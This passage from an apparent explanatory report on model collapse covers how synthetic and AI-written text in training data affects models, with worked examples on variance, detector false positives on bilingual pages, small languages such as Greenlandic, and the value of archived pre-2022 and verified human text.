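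*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes a similar objection to accumulation and proposes giving real and synthetic data different weights, which a developer can do only if the records are labeled. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

The most pessimistic result is a proof, described in *Context Collapse* (2026), that a synthetic share as low as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. As with fake survey answers, a larger dataset reduces random error but not a consistent bias. If 0.1% of records are synthetic and off by an average of 50 percentage points, the result shifts by 0.05 points, however many records there are. An error that small would matter for a model with almost no other errors, but it would hardly affect a city's estimate of bus use.

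Researchers also disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that developers need more human data than earlier work implied, and that adding small, fixed proportions doesn't stop collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, for normal distributions, any fixed share above zero is enough in the long run, as is a shrinking share if it shrinks slowly enough. But the estimates improve more slowly as the real share approaches zero.

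Both conclusions fit the example of women's heights. If ten of the 100 heights in each round are new measurements of real women, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the true value. With only one real measurement in each 100, it settles at about 66%. That prevents the complete loss of variety, but the resulting data would be a poor basis for planning a clothing range. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a model of the type used for images was stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh.

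Almost all of this evidence comes from equations and small models. Commercial models have improved greatly while the AI share of the web has grown, but their developers filter web data heavily and seldom say what they kept. Dolezal and colleagues note that most experiments train each model on the output of earlier models in the same series, and that nobody knows whether collapse is as severe when the text comes from many different models, as it does online.

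The study found some narrowing of the web's content. AI-assisted websites were more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, with average similarity scores 33% higher. The study found no statistically significant link between the AI share and factual errors, but with only 33 monthly samples, it could have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

### Filtering and deliberate synthetic data

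Developers also train on synthetic data on purpose. Generated text made up about 40% of the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, released in December 2024. Phi-4 did better on science and mathematics questions than the larger model that generated much of that text. This doesn't contradict the experiments on collapse, because Microsoft designed and checked its synthetic text instead of recycling whatever a model produced.

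Checking works best when something outside the model can judge the answer. Suppose that a model solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems, and that a program accepts every correct solution and 2% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are right is

60 ÷ (60 + 0.02 × 40) ≈ 99%

The checking program supplies information the model didn't have, but no comparable program exists for most public data. For example, no program can tell whether an invented tenant's account of damp is typical, so the only way to check is to ask real tenants.

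Filters that remove suspected AI text can also remove human writing. Of 20,100 pages from before 2022, the free detector that Visokay and colleagues used wrongly flagged 1,593, while the same company's commercial version flagged two. The free detector flagged 28.5% of the older pages that mixed English with another language, compared with 4.5% of those only in English, so deleting every flagged page would remove more than a quarter of the genuine bilingual pages. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites work showing that biased selection can speed up collapse, and a filter that relied on this detector would be biased in that way.

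### Rare facts, small languages and minority groups

A model's average quality can hide these losses. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting synthetic text in training data, describes language models whose writing stays fluent while their facts get worse. It also reports that collapse cuts off the rare end of a distribution instead of weakening everything equally. In public data, the rare end includes uncommon illnesses, villages with one bus a day and benefit rules that apply to a few hundred people. A model that has lost this information will still write confidently about these subjects.

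Small languages face a more immediate problem, because a modest amount of machine-written text can exceed everything people have written. In 2025 Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, agreed to close the edition in Greenlandic, which has under 60,000 speakers. The volunteer who ran it had reported that hardly any of its contributors spoke the language and that many articles were poor machine translations. Since developers treat Wikipedia as a reliable source, a model could have learned its Greenlandic from those translations and then produced more of them.

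Contamination is worse for minority groups because datasets contain fewer records about them, as the example of heights shows. Simulated survey respondents already vary too little, so training on their answers would make the members of each group look more alike than they are. If officials then used the model to plan a service for disabled people, it might describe a typical disabled person well but miss how much disabled people differ from one another.

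A small verified source can offset some of this, because developers can give it more weight in training than its size alone would. Wikipedia made up under 2% of the text that Meta gathered for the first Llama, but Meta trained the model on it about two and a half times, and on most of the web text only about once. Developers could do the same with a statistical agency's tables, a national dictionary or a well-kept register. They have to know which records are reliable, though, so a verified source loses most of this advantage once somebody merges it into an unlabelled file.

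### Text from before 2022 and certified human text

Old archives are the simplest source of text that AI didn't write. Common Crawl's snapshots from 2019 to 2021 each contain at least 1.1 billion pages of usable length, although many pages appear in more than one. The Internet Archive and national collections such as the UK Government Web Archive go back to the 1990s. The programmer John Graham-Cumming lists such sources on a website named after the steel, made before the first nuclear tests, that physicists once needed for sensitive radiation detectors.

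The date an archive saved a page is much better evidence than a detector's score, and better than the date printed on the page, which the owner can change. Archived text includes spam and some output from early programs, but the commercial detector flagged two of 20,100 older pages, which suggests they contained very little AI writing.

A model trained only on archived text from before 2022 wouldn't know the current rate of a benefit or the words that teenagers now use. Developers therefore need people to keep writing, and they need a way to recognise human writing. Dolezal and colleagues suggest keeping cryptographic records of human origin and having search engines rank verified human work higher. A signature shows who released a text but not who wrote it, so these records would still depend on the signer telling the truth. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, openly relies on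 the writer's word. Writers who want its "Human Authored" mark on a book sign an agreement that they wrote the text themselves.

Public bodies can do more to confirm that words came from a person when their staff deal with people face to face. A recorded interview or a transcript of a witness's court testimony shows that a person spoke the words. Statistical agencies can't release individual census or survey answers for training, because the law requires them to keep those answers confidential. They would need to collect training data separately, with each person's consent.

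Someone may also publish false documents so that models learn from them. Choosing sources based on who controls what gets added to them is a better defence than trusting a claim because many pages repeat it.

The case for collecting new human text is strongest for small languages. Suppose a language has 2 million words of genuine text online and 18 million words of machine translation. Recording 1,000 speakers for an hour each, at about 9,000 words an hour, would add 9 million words and raise the human share from 10% to 38%. The same amount of English would be less than a millionth of the text Meta used to train Llama 3. Paying each speaker $50 would cost $50,000, plus the cost of transcribing the recordings and paying people who know the language well enough to check them.
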